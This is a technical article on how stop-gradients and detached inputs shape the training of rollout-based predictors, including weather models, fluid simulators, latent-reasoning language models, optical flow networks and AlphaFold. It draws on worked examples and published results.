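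Cai and Lin come closest, since they started several training methods from the same weather model. Compared with one-step training, ordinary rollout training lowered the average error of their seven-day temperature forecasts by 0.13 degrees, and their own method, with its detached inputs, lowered it by 0.42. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which they used to measure how far the forecasts' overall statistics were from those of real weather, fell from 1.11 to 0.84 with rollouts and to 0.74 with their method. By this measure rollout training made the forecasts more realistic, though the score doesn't separate blurring from other defects. Their method's advantage over rollouts could come from the detached inputs, from training on one step instead of several, or from taking its inputs from a frozen copy of the model.

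### Vectors that only later losses train

Latent reasoning models feed back outputs that have no targets of their own, unlike weather forecasts, which always have them. A language model usually reasons in words, writing out intermediate steps before its answer. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, which instead feeds the model's last hidden state, a vector of numbers, straight back as the next input. After a fixed number of these vectors, the model returns to words and gives its answer.

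The training loss covers only the words after the vectors. In the notation of the previous section, the first loss is missing and only the feedback term acts through the vector. Hao and colleagues point out that this objective encourages a vector only to help predict what comes later, not to summarise the written step it replaces.

That signal was not enough to teach the model to reason. Hao and colleagues used a curriculum that first trained the model on written reasoning, then replaced the written steps with vectors a few at a time. GPT-2, a small model, correctly answered 34.1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8k when trained this way. Without the curriculum it answered 14.4% correctly, no better than the 16.5% for a model that answered immediately. A model that reasoned in writing answered 42.9% correctly.

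To see what the vectors contain, Hao and colleagues made the model return to words early on logic puzzles and examined the probabilities it gave to possible next steps. After one vector, the probability was spread over several steps, and after two it was more concentrated. In one puzzle, the most probable option at first had a probability of only 0.33, and the model then settled on a branch that started from a different option. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a search that keeps several paths open at once.

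Later experiments cast doubt on whether the models use the vectors this way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, stopped the reasoning early in Coconut and in CODI, a later model of the same type. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors. Models that reasoned in words needed between 47% and 98% of their written reasoning before their answers stopped changing. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could each answer immediately, reason in words or reason in vectors, so that all three modes had the same training data. On the puzzles, the vectors gave almost no advantage over answering immediately. This is consistent with Hao and colleagues' own results on the harder puzzles, where their model scored 97.0% with vectors and 95.5% when they kept the curriculum but left the vectors out.

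Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped the intermediate reasoning between unrelated exam questions. With written reasoning, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. With Coconut's vectors, it barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%. Three other models showed the same contrast. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders. However, they had fine-tuned the models on logic puzzles and ran the swaps on general exam questions, so the vectors may have been useless only because the models weren't trained on that task.

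On school mathematics problems, by contrast, the models Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested needed at least some of their vectors, and the vectors were often readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe read each vector by comparing it with the model's internal representation of each word and number and listing the ten closest. One problem was to find how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 were the closest matches at successive points, in the order a person would calculate them.

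When the models answered correctly, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete correct calculation in 65% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. For wrong answers the range was 24% to 36%, and for calculations borrowed from other problems it was 2% to 8%. In these tests, the search could take starting numbers from the question itself. When it could not, the rate for correct answers fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models, because their vectors mostly held results and not the numbers used to calculate them.

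Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed one number in a question and checked whether the decoded intermediate result changed as it should. For 67% of the smaller Coconut model's correct answers, they found a calculation in which every step passed all three such checks. This shows that the vectors respond sensibly to the question, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the models use the decoded calculations.

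The readable numbers may also come more from the curriculum than from the later losses. Both models learned from written solutions. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes how CODI also has a partial target, since its training pulls some hidden states towards those of a version that reasons in words. A model that learned to use such vectors without written examples might produce ones that are much harder to read. So far, later losses have produced vectors that the model ignores on some tasks and vectors that hold ordinary intermediate results on others.

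### Forecasts that have their own target

CycleGAN shows that a network can meet an output's own target well enough for the output to look right, and still use that output to pass detailed information to the next stage. However, its generated maps only had to pass a loose test of realism, and the evidence is much weaker for forecasts scored against exact values.

Blurring changes what a weather map means to its user. A blurred five-day forecast shows an average of possible weather patterns, and the real weather probably won't look like that average. But under squared error the average is the best estimate of the target, so blurring alone doesn't show that later losses have pulled a forecast away from that estimate.

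A better sign would be a loss of accuracy at the first step. *GraphCast* reports that versions trained on longer rollouts tended to be less accurate at short range and more accurate at long range. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) found that more multi-step fine-tuning generally raised the six-hour error, with one exception. So early forecasts do move away from their own best values. The gradient through the feedback path may not be the reason, because the same parameters produce every step, and training on later steps can therefore change the first step without it. In the noisy-thermometer example, about three quarters of the shift remained when that gradient was stopped.

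Hidden marks in a forecast do not prove that a later loss shaped it either, because they can arise without one. Cai and Lin's classifier recognised the forecasts of a model that had learned from one-step errors.

A direct test would train two copies of a weather model from the same starting parameters, on the same rollouts and with the same loss, using a stop-gradient in only one. Researchers could compare the error of the first forecast in each copy, then use Chu and colleagues' noise test, adding a faint disturbance to that forecast before the model reads it again. If the later forecasts worsened much more in the copy trained with the full gradient, its first forecast would probably encode extra information for later steps besides the predicted weather. Such information would be useful because, after a few steps, many weather models can access the original observations only through their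 own outputs.

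## Where can the path be cut, and what does each cut leave in place?

Most ways of training a sequential predictor use the same loop. They differ in what each step passes to the next and in which steps' losses count:

```python
state, total = start, 0.0
for k in range(steps):
    forecast = model(state)
    total = total + weight[k] * loss(forecast, truth[k])
    state = feed(forecast, truth[k])      # what the next step reads
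total.backward()
```

With the full gradient, a four-step rollout has ten terms. In the grid below, each row is a loss, and each column is the forecast through which the parameters affect it:

```
          forecast 1   forecast 2   forecast 3   forecast 4
loss 1    own
loss 2    feedback     own
loss 3    feedback     feedback     own
loss 4    feedback     feedback     feedback     own
```

If `feed` returns the forecast unchanged, all ten terms remain. Other choices of `feed` remove some terms or change the inputs at which training computes them.

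### True values and sampled words

In teacher forcing, `feed` returns the true value, which doesn't depend on the parameters, so the six feedback terms disappear. The four own-loss terms remain, each computed on real data.

Bengio and colleagues used scheduled sampling for image captioning. As *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes the method, the model samples a word, either that word or the true one is passed on at random, and the process moves to the next position. Bengio and colleagues made the random choice separately for each word. Choosing once per caption worked about as badly as always using the model's own words, and they attributed this to runs of errors early in training. In both versions, only own-loss terms remain, because picking a word has no useful derivative.

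Because a simulator's outputs are continuous, scheduled sampling can keep some of its feedback terms. A feedback term is kept only if every input along its path is the model's own output. Sankaran, Wang and Perdikaris (2026), in *Small Models, Strong Priors*, fine-tuned a fluid simulator this way on eight-step rollouts, lowering the probability of a true input from 1 to 0.1 during training. The longest feedback term passes through seven inputs, so it is never kept at the start, is kept in fewer than 1% of rollouts when the probability reaches 0.5, and is kept in about 48% at the end. The schedule therefore introduces short feedback terms before long ones.

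Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2017) explain in *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* what language models lose without feedback terms. Suppose a model should write "The cat purrs" but writes "The dog barks". Scheduled sampling trains it to continue "The dog" with "purrs", which makes little sense. The loss on the second word favors "cat", but it doesn't include the harm that choosing "dog" did to the third word.

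Goyal and colleagues replace the chosen word with a weighted blend of all the words. A sharpness setting α controls how strongly the top word dominates. Suppose "dog" scores 2.0, "cat" scores 1.9 and every other word scores far lower. With α = 10, the blend is 73% "dog" and 27% "cat", and raising the score of "cat" by 0.01 raises its share by about 2 percentage points. With α = 100, the blend is almost entirely "dog", and the same change has practically no effect. A sharper blend is closer to the input the model will get in use, but it gives a useful gradient only when two words are nearly tied. A second version first adds random noise to the scores to imitate sampling. The best translation score for this version was 20.6 BLEU, against 19.7 for ordinary scheduled sampling with sampled words.

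A straight-through gradient avoids feeding the model blends. The next step reads the real word, and the backward pass uses the derivative of the blend:

```python
state = word + blend - blend.detach()     # value of word, gradient of blend
```

This does the opposite of a detach, since it supplies a gradient where the true one is zero or undefined. It restores all the feedback terms, but only approximately, because the later loss was not computed from the blend.

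### Detached forecasts

The simplest way to cut the path is to have `feed` return `forecast.detach()`. This keeps the four own-loss terms, as teacher forcing does, but from the second step on, training computes them on the model's own forecasts.

Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling (2022), in *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, introduced a variant called the pushforward trick for models that simulate fluid-like flows. They run the model for two steps, backpropagate only through the second, and add the ordinary one-step loss on real data. Averaged over the training data, the total loss is the same as for a two-step rollout that detaches the first forecast and keeps both losses.

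Brandstetter and colleagues found it important not to send the gradient through the first step. This made training faster and apparently more stable, though they say they are not sure why. The first step is meant to supply realistic errors that the second step can learn to tolerate. They guess that a gradient through both steps would also train the first step to make less harmful errors, which would give the second step less practice.

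Stop-gradient leaves less of the gradient in place when there are more steps. Sankaran and colleagues tested an eight-step version that passes the gradient only through the last forecast, which leaves one of 36 terms. It lost more one-step accuracy than the other methods they tried, perhaps because its loss doesn't include any forecasts made from real data.

A replay buffer lets a model train on the inputs of a late step without rerunning all the steps before it. Each update takes a stored forecast from the buffer, predicts one step further, compares the result with the archive for that date, adjusts the parameters and stores the new forecast. Training also occasionally puts a real state back into the buffer. Each update has a single own-loss term, whose input may lie many steps into a rollout. No explicit detach is needed because the buffer stores only numbers, not the calculation that produced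 them.

However, the stored forecasts come from older versions of the model. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) describes the same problem, which it calls hysteresis, in any method that updates parameters partway through a sequence. Small update steps reduce it but make training slower.

### Partial cuts

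Truncated backpropagation through time splits the sequence into chunks and detaches only between them. Splitting a 12-step sequence into chunks of four keeps all 12 own-loss terms and the 18 of 66 feedback terms that start and end in the same chunk. With one-step chunks, truncated backpropagation is the same as the detached rollout, provided that only the output passes from step to step.

A developer can also block gradients through the model's memory while letting them flow through its outputs. Armegioiu (2026), in *Memory-Conditioned Flow-Matching for Stable Autoregressive PDE Rollouts*, trains a gas-flow simulator that keeps a short summary of each past state. Armegioiu detaches each summary before storing it, to prevent unstable gradients over long distances, but lets gradients flow through the predicted states within a short training window. Later losses in that window can therefore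 still adjust earlier forecasts through the predicted values.

Another option is to let a fraction b of the gradient through:

```python
state = b * forecast + (1 - b) * forecast.detach()
```

The value is unchanged, and a feedback term that crosses n inputs shrinks by a factor of bⁿ. In the coin example, where step 1 had to pass the coin's result to step 2 inside a forecast, this has less effect than one might expect:

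| Fraction b | a | w | First loss | Second loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.48 | 1.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 4.65 | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 or less | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a tenth of the gradient, the first forecast still deviates half as far from its best value as before, and it still reveals the coin completely. This is because halving the gradient here leads to the same solution as doubling the weight of the first loss, which penalizes deviations more heavily but doesn't rule them out. The message disappears only when b is no larger than the penalty on w, which was 0.01.

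Stop-gradient has a further use in rollouts, on the weights of the losses. One of the methods that Sankaran and colleagues compare gives a step little weight until the model predicts the earlier steps well. For two steps, the total is:

```
L1 + exp(-ε · L1) · L2
```

With ε = 5, L1 = 0.1 and L2 = 1, raising the first loss by 0.01 would lower the total by about 0.02, so training that differentiated through the weight would make the first forecast worse. Treating the weight as a constant prevents this and leaves the feedback terms unchanged.

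The table counts the terms for a four-step rollout. It covers only gradients that flow through the outputs' values, so a hidden state or cache may carry others.

| Method | What the next step reads | Own-loss terms | Feedback terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full gradient | forecast | 4 | 6 |
| Teacher forcing | true value | 4 | 0 |
| Scheduled sampling of words | true or sampled word | 4 | 0 |
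| Scheduled sampling with a gradient | true value or forecast | 4 | those that cross no true input |
| Straight-through | sampled word | 4 | 6, approximate |
| Detached rollout | forecast | 4 | 0 |
| Pushforward, last loss only | forecast | 1 | 0 |
| Replay buffer | stored forecast | 1 per update | 0 |
| Truncation in chunks of two | forecast | 4 | 2 |
| Scaled gradient | forecast | 4 | 6, reduced |

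### Models that refine one answer

Some models predict the same target several times, starting each attempt from the previous one. Their developers routinely detach the answer between attempts.

RAFT (Teed and Deng, 2020) estimates optical flow, which is how far each pixel moves between two video frames. It starts from zero motion and repeatedly adds a correction, 12 times during training. The loss scores every estimate, weighting each one 25% more than the one before. The published code detaches the current estimate at the start of each update, so the gradient passes through the correction but not through the estimate it is added to. The code leaves the hidden state attached, so gradients from later losses can still reach earlier updates through it.

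The cut greatly affects the first correction, which is part of all 12 estimates. Together, the 11 later losses have about 53 times the weight of the first. If the gradient passed through the estimates and they all erred in the same direction, the later losses would almost entirely determine the first correction. With the cut, that correction has to be good by itself, apart from what the hidden state contributes.

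Teed and Deng took the idea from *Improving Optical Flow on a Pyramid Level* (Hofinger, Bulò and colleagues, 2019), which studies models that estimate motion at a coarse resolution and refine it at finer ones. Hofinger and colleagues give two reasons for the cut. First, the finer level uses the coarse estimate to look up image features between pixels, and the derivative of this lookup jumps whenever the position crosses a pixel boundary. Second, when a small object moves against its background, it can be visible at the finer level but not at the coarser one, so the two levels' losses pull the coarse estimate in different directions.

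They measured this conflict by comparing the gradient a level's estimate receives from its own loss with the gradient it receives from the next level. These are the two parts of the bracket in the earlier derivation, and on average they pointed in opposite directions. The two parts must cancel on average wherever training with the full gradient settles, as +0.6 and -0.6 did in the coin example, so their opposition alone doesn't show harm. The training loss fell further when Hofinger and colleagues stopped the gradient between levels, which is better evidence of harm.

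AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, runs its whole network several times and feeds the result back in, a procedure called recycling. According to the supplement to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, training uses a random number of passes between one and four, applies a stop-gradient to everything recycled, and computes the loss only on the last pass. The recycled material includes internal representations as well as the predicted structure, so gradients are blocked along both routes. Each update resembles the pushforward trick. But because any of the four passes may be the last, the average gradient is a quarter of the one from a detached rollout with a loss at every pass. This trains every pass to be accurate while storing only one pass for backpropagation.

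AlphaFold 2 has a second, narrower stop-gradient in the part of the network that places the atoms. This part moves and turns each piece of the protein over eight rounds. According to the blog article *Inside AlphaFold2*, the network stops gradients through the orientations between rounds to prevent "lever effects". A piece's orientation sets the direction of its next move, so a slight turn early on can shift the final position a long way, and the gradient grows with that distance. Gradients still flow through the positions.

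The Tiny Recursive Model, released in 2025, is a small reasoning network that Sankaran and colleagues cite as a precedent for their own. It has 7 million parameters and solves puzzles such as sudoku by repeatedly revising an answer and a hidden state. Each training round makes three passes. The first two run without gradients, and the third backpropagates through all of its own revisions. After a loss and a parameter update, the code detaches both the answer and the hidden state and starts the next round from them, for up to 16 rounds. Gradients from a later round therefore can't reach an earlier one through the answer or the hidden state, and each later round starts from an answer that slightly older parameters produced.

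### Where training settles

A detached gradient is a biased estimate of the full one, so the error doesn't average out with more data. Vicol and colleagues criticize truncated backpropagation for this bias, which can make it neglect long-term effects. Unbiased alternatives exist, but they take a lot of computation or memory. For example, real-time recurrent learning carries the derivatives forward along with the state. For a state of 1,000 numbers and a model with a million parameters, that means storing a billion derivatives. Vicol and colleagues' own method adds random disturbances to the parameters, keeps a running sum of them across truncated pieces, and estimates the gradient from how the losses change.

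Whether the bias is a defect depends on why the developer made the cut. Approximating the missing gradient terms would help a developer who truncates to save memory, but not one who wants each forecast to be a best estimate.

If every step has its own parameters, detached training leads to an equilibrium in which each step is the best response to the inputs it gets. The first step settles first because later steps don't affect it. The second then adapts to the first step's outputs, and so on down the rollout. Training can't cycle as long as each step's optimization problem is well behaved.

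Shared parameters change this, because each later loss still alters the function that makes the earlier forecasts. For the one-parameter temperature model, the remaining influence can be calculated exactly. The forecast for day k is the starting temperature multiplied k times by w. The full gradient sums equal contributions from all k occurrences of w, while the detached gradient includes only the last. Detaching therefore has the same effect as keeping the full gradient and dividing day k's loss by k. In the noisy-thermometer example, the second day's loss still has half its weight after a detach, which is why most of the shift remained.

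In that case the detached gradient does belong to a real loss function. In others, it can point the wrong way. Suppose a model forecasts each value as b - 3x, where x is the previous value and training adjusts only b. The data are 1, 2, -1, which b = 5 fits perfectly. If b is slightly too high, at 5.1, the forecasts are 2.1 and -1.2, with errors of +0.1 and -0.2:

```
detached gradient = 2·(0.1) + 2·(-0.2)          = -0.2
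full gradient     = 2·(0.1) + 2·(-0.2)·(1 - 3)  = +1.0
```

Training moves b against the gradient, so the full gradient lowers b and the detached gradient raises it further. The second forecast is too low, and raising b would increase it if its input stayed constant. But a higher b also raises the first forecast, which lowers the second by three times as much. With a step size of 0.1, the error in b grows by 20% per update and reaches about 3.8 after 20 updates. Teacher forcing would have found b = 5.

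If the model multiplies x by -k instead of -3, detached training diverges whenever k is above 2. Training on only the last step's loss diverges whenever k is above 1, so the one-step loss that Brandstetter and colleagues add raises the threshold from 1 to 2 in this example. Multipliers this negative are extreme for a single variable. A simulator with short time steps changes its state only a little at each step, so its sensitivity is close to +1 and the problem doesn't arise.

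With two variables, training can also go in circles. Let b and x each be a pair of numbers, and replace -3 with this matrix:

```
-2  -1
 1  -2
```

If b is off by (1, 0), the first forecast is off by (1, 0) and the second by (-1, 1). The detached gradient is proportional to the sum of these forecast errors, (0, 1), which is at right angles to the error in b. The gradient is at right angles to any other error in b too. With very small steps, b circles the correct value forever, and with larger steps it spirals outwards. No loss function has this gradient, because following a loss function's gradient downhill can't lead back to the starting point. Shen and colleagues' warning about cycles therefore applies even to a model that could fit its data perfectly.

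### Detaching the target instead of the input

Temporal-difference learning, a standard method for training systems that act to earn rewards, also stops a gradient between a model's own predictions. Such a system estimates the value of a situation, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on. A chess program, for instance, might estimate its chance of winning before and after a move, then adjust the earlier estimate towards the later one. It treats the later estimate as a constant, an approach known as a semi-gradient:

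```
detached rollout:      loss( model(detach(m1)), y2 )
temporal difference:   loss( V(now), reward + 0.9·detach(V(next)) )
```

The rollout takes the model's own prediction as input and has a fixed target, while temporal-difference learning takes real input and uses the model's own prediction as part of the target. A typical discount factor for later rewards is 0.9.

Suppose a blunder turns a good chess position into a lost one. Without the detach, training would reduce the mismatch between the estimates before and after the blunder partly by raising the later one, even though it already reflects the blunder.

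A standard example shows that this method can diverge too. Two situations have estimated values w and 2w, and there are no rewards, so w should be 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving from the first situation to the second gives the first a target of 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. If w is 1, the first situation's estimate is 1 and its target is 1.8, so training raises w. The target then rises 1.8 times as much as the estimate, so w keeps growing.

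In ordinary use, training on the second situation as well keeps the method from diverging. If the game ends there with no reward, the estimate of 2w gets a target of 0, which pulls w down five times as strongly as the first situation pushes it up. Divergence then requires the first situation to appear in the training data more than five times as often as the second, which can happen when a system learns from experience that its current behavior didn't produce. The b - 3x model can diverge even though its two steps occur equally often.

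Leemon Baird published a larger example of this divergence in 1995 and proposed differentiating through the target as well. In the two-situation example, the squared error is then (1.8w - w)² = 0.64w², and following its gradient brings w to 0. But the full gradient brings back the problem with the blunder, and when outcomes are random, training with it can settle on the wrong values even with unlimited data.

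## What does cutting the path cost in accuracy?

In physics simulators, a stop-gradient usually reduces long-range accuracy somewhat, though less than training without rollouts does. The most direct evidence comes from List and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 networks with and without the gradient through earlier outputs. The effect on the first forecast is less clear, because few researchers have measured it.

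### Three ways to train the same simulator

A physics simulator calculates how a system, such as a fluid, changes from one moment to the next. To build a fast neural version, researchers usually run a slow, accurate solver to produce training data, then train a network to give similar results on a coarser grid. List and colleagues trained each network in three ways:

| Training | What later steps read | Gradient through earlier outputs |
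| --- | --- | --- |
| One-step | there are no later steps | none |
| Detached rollout | the model's own output | no |
| Full-gradient rollout | the model's own output | yes |

Training on a detached rollout instead of single steps exposes the network to its own errors. Using the full gradient then adds only long-range credit, the information about how an early output affected later errors. The forward calculation and the loss stay the same. Most studies of rollout training compare only one-step training with full-gradient rollouts, so they can't separate the two effects.

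List and colleagues used the same data and random seeds for all three methods and typically trained 8 to 20 copies of each network. A rollout processes several states per update, so in one system they gave one-step training larger batches to compensate, but its results did not improve.

The main experiments used three systems: the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, the wake behind a cylinder, and a turbulent flow driven by a steady force. The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation produces chaotic waves along a line and is a popular test that takes little compute. Smaller tests covered a three-dimensional version of these waves and airflow around a wing near the speed of sound.

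Each network performed one of two tasks. In the correction task, a crude conventional solver takes each step and the network corrects the result. In the prediction task, the network computes each step without a solver.

### Networks that correct a solver

For correction tasks, List and colleagues report average improvements over one-step training of 33% with detached rollouts and 92% with the full gradient. These percentages seem to be on different scales. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute 33% to exposure and another 15% to long-range gradients, which would add up to a 48% cut in error. One-step error would then be 1.92 times the full-gradient error, or 92% higher, which is probably where the 92% comes from.

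Their detailed results suggest smaller gains. Averaging the error ratios for the 13 networks in the main comparison, with equal weight for each, gives a cut of 16% with detached rollouts and 37% with the full gradient. The results also vary widely between networks:

| System | Parameters | One-step error | Detached | Full gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chaotic waves | 2,000 | 0.256 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
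| Chaotic waves | 1 million | 0.0013 | 0.0020 | 0.0013 |
| Cylinder wake | 6,300 | 0.00078 | 0.00042 | 0.00026 |
| Cylinder wake | 1 million | 0.00013 | 0.00009 | 0.00008 |
| Turbulence | 32,000 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 | 0.0036 |
| Turbulence | 1 million | 0.00102 | 0.00084 | 0.00080 |

The huge gain in the first row is partly due to instability. That network's one-step errors varied so much between runs that a few failed runs probably account for most of the average error.

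Detached rollouts kept about four fifths of the full gradient's advantage for the largest wake and turbulence networks, but were about 50% worse than no rollout for the largest chaotic-wave network. List and colleagues suggest that a large network already matches the true dynamics closely, so it gains little from exposure to its own errors, while the inaccurate gradient still harms its training.

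The stop-gradient also saves computing time, though how much depends on the software and the solver. One turbulence network took 3.6 hours to train on single steps, 10 hours with detached rollouts and 16 hours with the full gradient. A chaotic-wave network took 84 minutes with detached rollouts and 87 minutes with the full gradient.

Many research groups can't use the full gradient in a correction task, because it has to pass through the conventional solver and most existing solvers don't compute derivatives. A group could rewrite the solver so that it does, keep it as it is and use detached rollouts, or drop it and train a network to predict alone with the full gradient. List and colleagues compared the last two options at equal network size. In their tests, dropping the solver hurt accuracy far more than losing the full gradient. Errors with the solver were about 13 times lower on average,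 and about 5 times lower for turbulence.

### Networks that predict alone

In prediction tasks, List and colleagues found that detached rollouts improved on one-step training by 41%, and that the full gradient improved on detached rollouts by a further 30%. Small networks often did better with the stop-gradient:

| System | Parameters | One-step error | Detached | Full gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
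| Chaotic waves | 33,000 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Chaotic waves | 1 million | 0.129 | 0.092 | 0.058 |
| Cylinder wake | 67,000 | 0.073 | 0.0017 | 0.0023 |
| Cylinder wake | 1 million | 0.00027 | 0.00033 | 0.00010 |
| Turbulence | 1 million | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Air around a wing | 8 million | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

For turbulence and the wing, the largest networks did equally well with either gradient, so exposure accounts for the whole gain.

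List and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the task by letting an accurate solver cover part of each time step and leaving the rest to the network. When the solver covered 90% of the step, detached rollouts gave the lowest error. They attribute this to a small mismatch between the two gradients when the task is easy. This explanation would fit the earlier result that both gradients vanish when a model makes no errors. It is harder to reconcile with the million-parameter correction network, which was also very accurate but did worst with detached rollouts.

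### How long can the rollout be?

Longer rollouts expose a network to more of the states it will meet in use, but eventually both gradients fail. List and colleagues continued training from the same one-step network with rollouts of different lengths, on the correction task for chaotic waves:

| Steps in training rollout | Detached error | Full-gradient error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
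| 4 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 0.27 |
| 16 | diverged | 0.24 |
| 20 | diverged | 3.5 |

Up to four steps, the difference between the methods is smaller than the variation between runs. After that, detached training gets worse and then breaks down, while full-gradient training improves until 16 steps. The best full-gradient result is about a quarter better than the best detached one.

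Detached training fails because its gradient drifts further from the true gradient as the rollout gets longer. Removing the feedback terms does harm mainly when they point in a different direction from the remaining terms. This can happen because the effect of an early change can turn in another direction before it reaches a later loss.

Suppose the state is a pair of numbers, and each step rotates it by 30° and enlarges it by 8.4%. This is the average rate at which small differences grow in List and colleagues' chaotic system. The model has learned the rotation and growth correctly, but also adds a constant pair, b, that is slightly wrong. The full gradient always points straight along the error in b, so following it downhill corrects b directly. The detached gradient turns away as the rollout gets longer:

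| Steps | Missing terms | Angle between the two gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 1 | 0° |
| 4 | 6 of 10 | 32° |
| 6 | 15 of 21 | 53° |
| 10 | 45 of 55 | 91° |
| 12 | 66 of 78 | 99° |

Beyond 90°, each update makes b worse. The 30° rotation is arbitrary, so the breakdown near 12 steps in both tables is a coincidence.

List and colleagues argue that detached training is limited by the number of steps as well as the simulated time, since every extra step adds another cut. In this example, simulated time matters much more. If each step covers half as much time, with half the rotation and growth, the angle passes 90° at 19 steps instead of 10. The wake results also fit this explanation. Detached rollouts still helped at 16 steps in the wake, but those steps cover only about a sixth of the time the cylinder takes to shed a vortex. For the chaotic waves, 12 steps cover about one characteristic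 time, in which a small difference grows by a factor of 2.7. An experiment that varied only the length of the time step would show whether step count or simulated time matters more.

The full gradient, by contrast, fails because it keeps the feedback terms, whose products of Jacobians grow too large in a chaotic system. At the average rate for the chaotic waves, a term grows by a factor of about 3.6 over 16 steps, 5 over 20 and 3,100 over 100. List and colleagues cite a theorem that, for a chaotic model, this growth has no limit as the rollout gets longer.

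An exploding gradient is still mathematically correct, but it is no longer useful for choosing parameter updates. The simulated waves stay within a limited range, so the loss can't keep rising that steeply for long. The gradient therefore describes the loss only very close to the current parameters, and an ordinary update moves far outside that region.

Growth is uneven, and a partly trained network can be more chaotic than the system it imitates, which may explain why training failed at 20 steps even though average growth was only fivefold. List and colleagues therefore recommend starting with one step and lengthening the rollout gradually. In their tests, cutting the gradient into two or three sections didn't help. Leaving the first step out of the loss and the gradient helped slightly when training began directly with six steps. The full gradient with a gradual start gave the best results.

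### What happens to the first forecast

List and colleagues scored whole rollouts, so their results don't show whether a stop-gradient keeps the first forecast closer to its own target. Sankaran and colleagues measured short-range and long-range accuracy separately. They took a simulator of a turbulent layer between hot and cold gas, already trained on single steps, and fine-tuned it. Their error measure is scaled so that forecasting the average everywhere scores about 1.

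| Fine-tuning method | One-step error (median) | Error at steps 2–8 | Error at steps 27–56 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1466 | 0.380 | 1.024 |
| Full gradient, 4 steps | 0.1487 | 0.319 | 0.931 |
| Full gradient, 8 steps | 0.1595 | 0.319 | 0.897 |
| Pushforward, 4 steps | 0.1628 | 0.351 | 0.900 |
| Pushforward, 8 steps | 0.1851 | 0.371 | 0.966 |
| Scheduled sampling, 8 steps | 0.1505 | 0.316 | 0.874 |

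In this comparison, pushforward, which detaches the earlier forecasts, was less accurate than the full gradient over eight steps at both one-step and long-range prediction. With the full gradient, the one-step error rose by 9% and the long-range error fell by 12%. With pushforward, the one-step error rose by 26% and the long-range error fell by 6%.

However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stop-gradient, because Sankaran and colleagues' pushforward also drops the losses on all but the last forecast. The fluid simulator in *FluxNet* (2026) keeps the one-step loss, as the original pushforward method did. A fairer comparison would detach the forecasts and keep all eight losses, as List and colleagues did.

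Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Sankaran and colleagues also tested a method that is equivalent to full-gradient training at one setting, where its long-range error was 0.877, compared with 0.897 for full-gradient training in the table. If both runs used eight steps, a gap of 0.02 means little. The gap in one-step error between eight-step pushforward and the full gradient is much larger than that, but it comes from a single dataset.

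Scheduled sampling did best at long range and raised the median one-step error by only 3%. This version also sends gradients through the model's outputs, so much of the one-step error that the full gradient adds seems avoidable without a stop-gradient.

The result also depends on the error measure. The eight-step full gradient raised the median one-step error but lowered the mean squared error by 2%, probably because the worst forecasts improved. Pushforward raised both errors.

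### Trading the first step for later ones

Sankaran and colleagues explain the trade-off with a bound, which is a worst-case version of the earlier recurrence for error growth. Here ε is the largest error that the model makes in one step from a true input, and L is the largest factor by which it can enlarge the difference between two inputs. After n steps from a perfect start:

```
error after n steps ≤ ε · (1 + L + L² + ... + L^(n-1))
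                    = ε · (L^n - 1) / (L - 1)      if L is not 1
```

One-step training reduces ε but doesn't directly control L. Rollout training lowers the total, and can do so by accepting a larger ε in return for a smaller L. The table compares two models, the second of which is 50% less accurate over one step but less sensitive to its input:

| Steps | Bound with ε = 0.010, L = 1.2 | Bound with ε = 0.015, L = 1.1 |
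| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.074 | 0.092 |
| 9 | 0.208 | 0.204 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.86 |

The second model's bound is lower from the ninth step on. If L is at most 1, errors at worst add up, and one-step accuracy determines how accurate long forecasts can be.

Chaos limits this trade-off. A model that reproduces a chaotic system must also reproduce how fast small differences grow, so its L can't be below the system's average growth factor per step, which is 1.084 for List and colleagues' chaotic waves. Training can lower L below that factor only by making the model less faithful, for instance by smoothing away the fine detail that grows fastest. The bound describes the worst case. Sankaran and colleagues infer the trade-off from the loss of one-step accuracy and didn't measure L before and after fine-tuning.

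The pattern recurs across their other data. They used scheduled sampling to fine-tune models of two sizes on each of eight datasets. The one-step error rose in 15 of the 16 cases and stayed the same in the other. The error at steps 21 to 60 fell in 10 of the 14 cases where the data lasted that long.

Rollout training with gradients reduces one-step accuracy by widely varying amounts. For sound waves scattering in a maze, the larger model's one-step error rose by 6% and its long-range error fell by 34%. For a shear flow, where layers of fluid slide past each other, the smaller model's one-step error became 13 times larger, from 0.0024 to 0.031, while its long-range error fell only from 1.07 to 0.83. Without a detached version for comparison, we can't tell how much of the increase in one-step error comes from the gradients.

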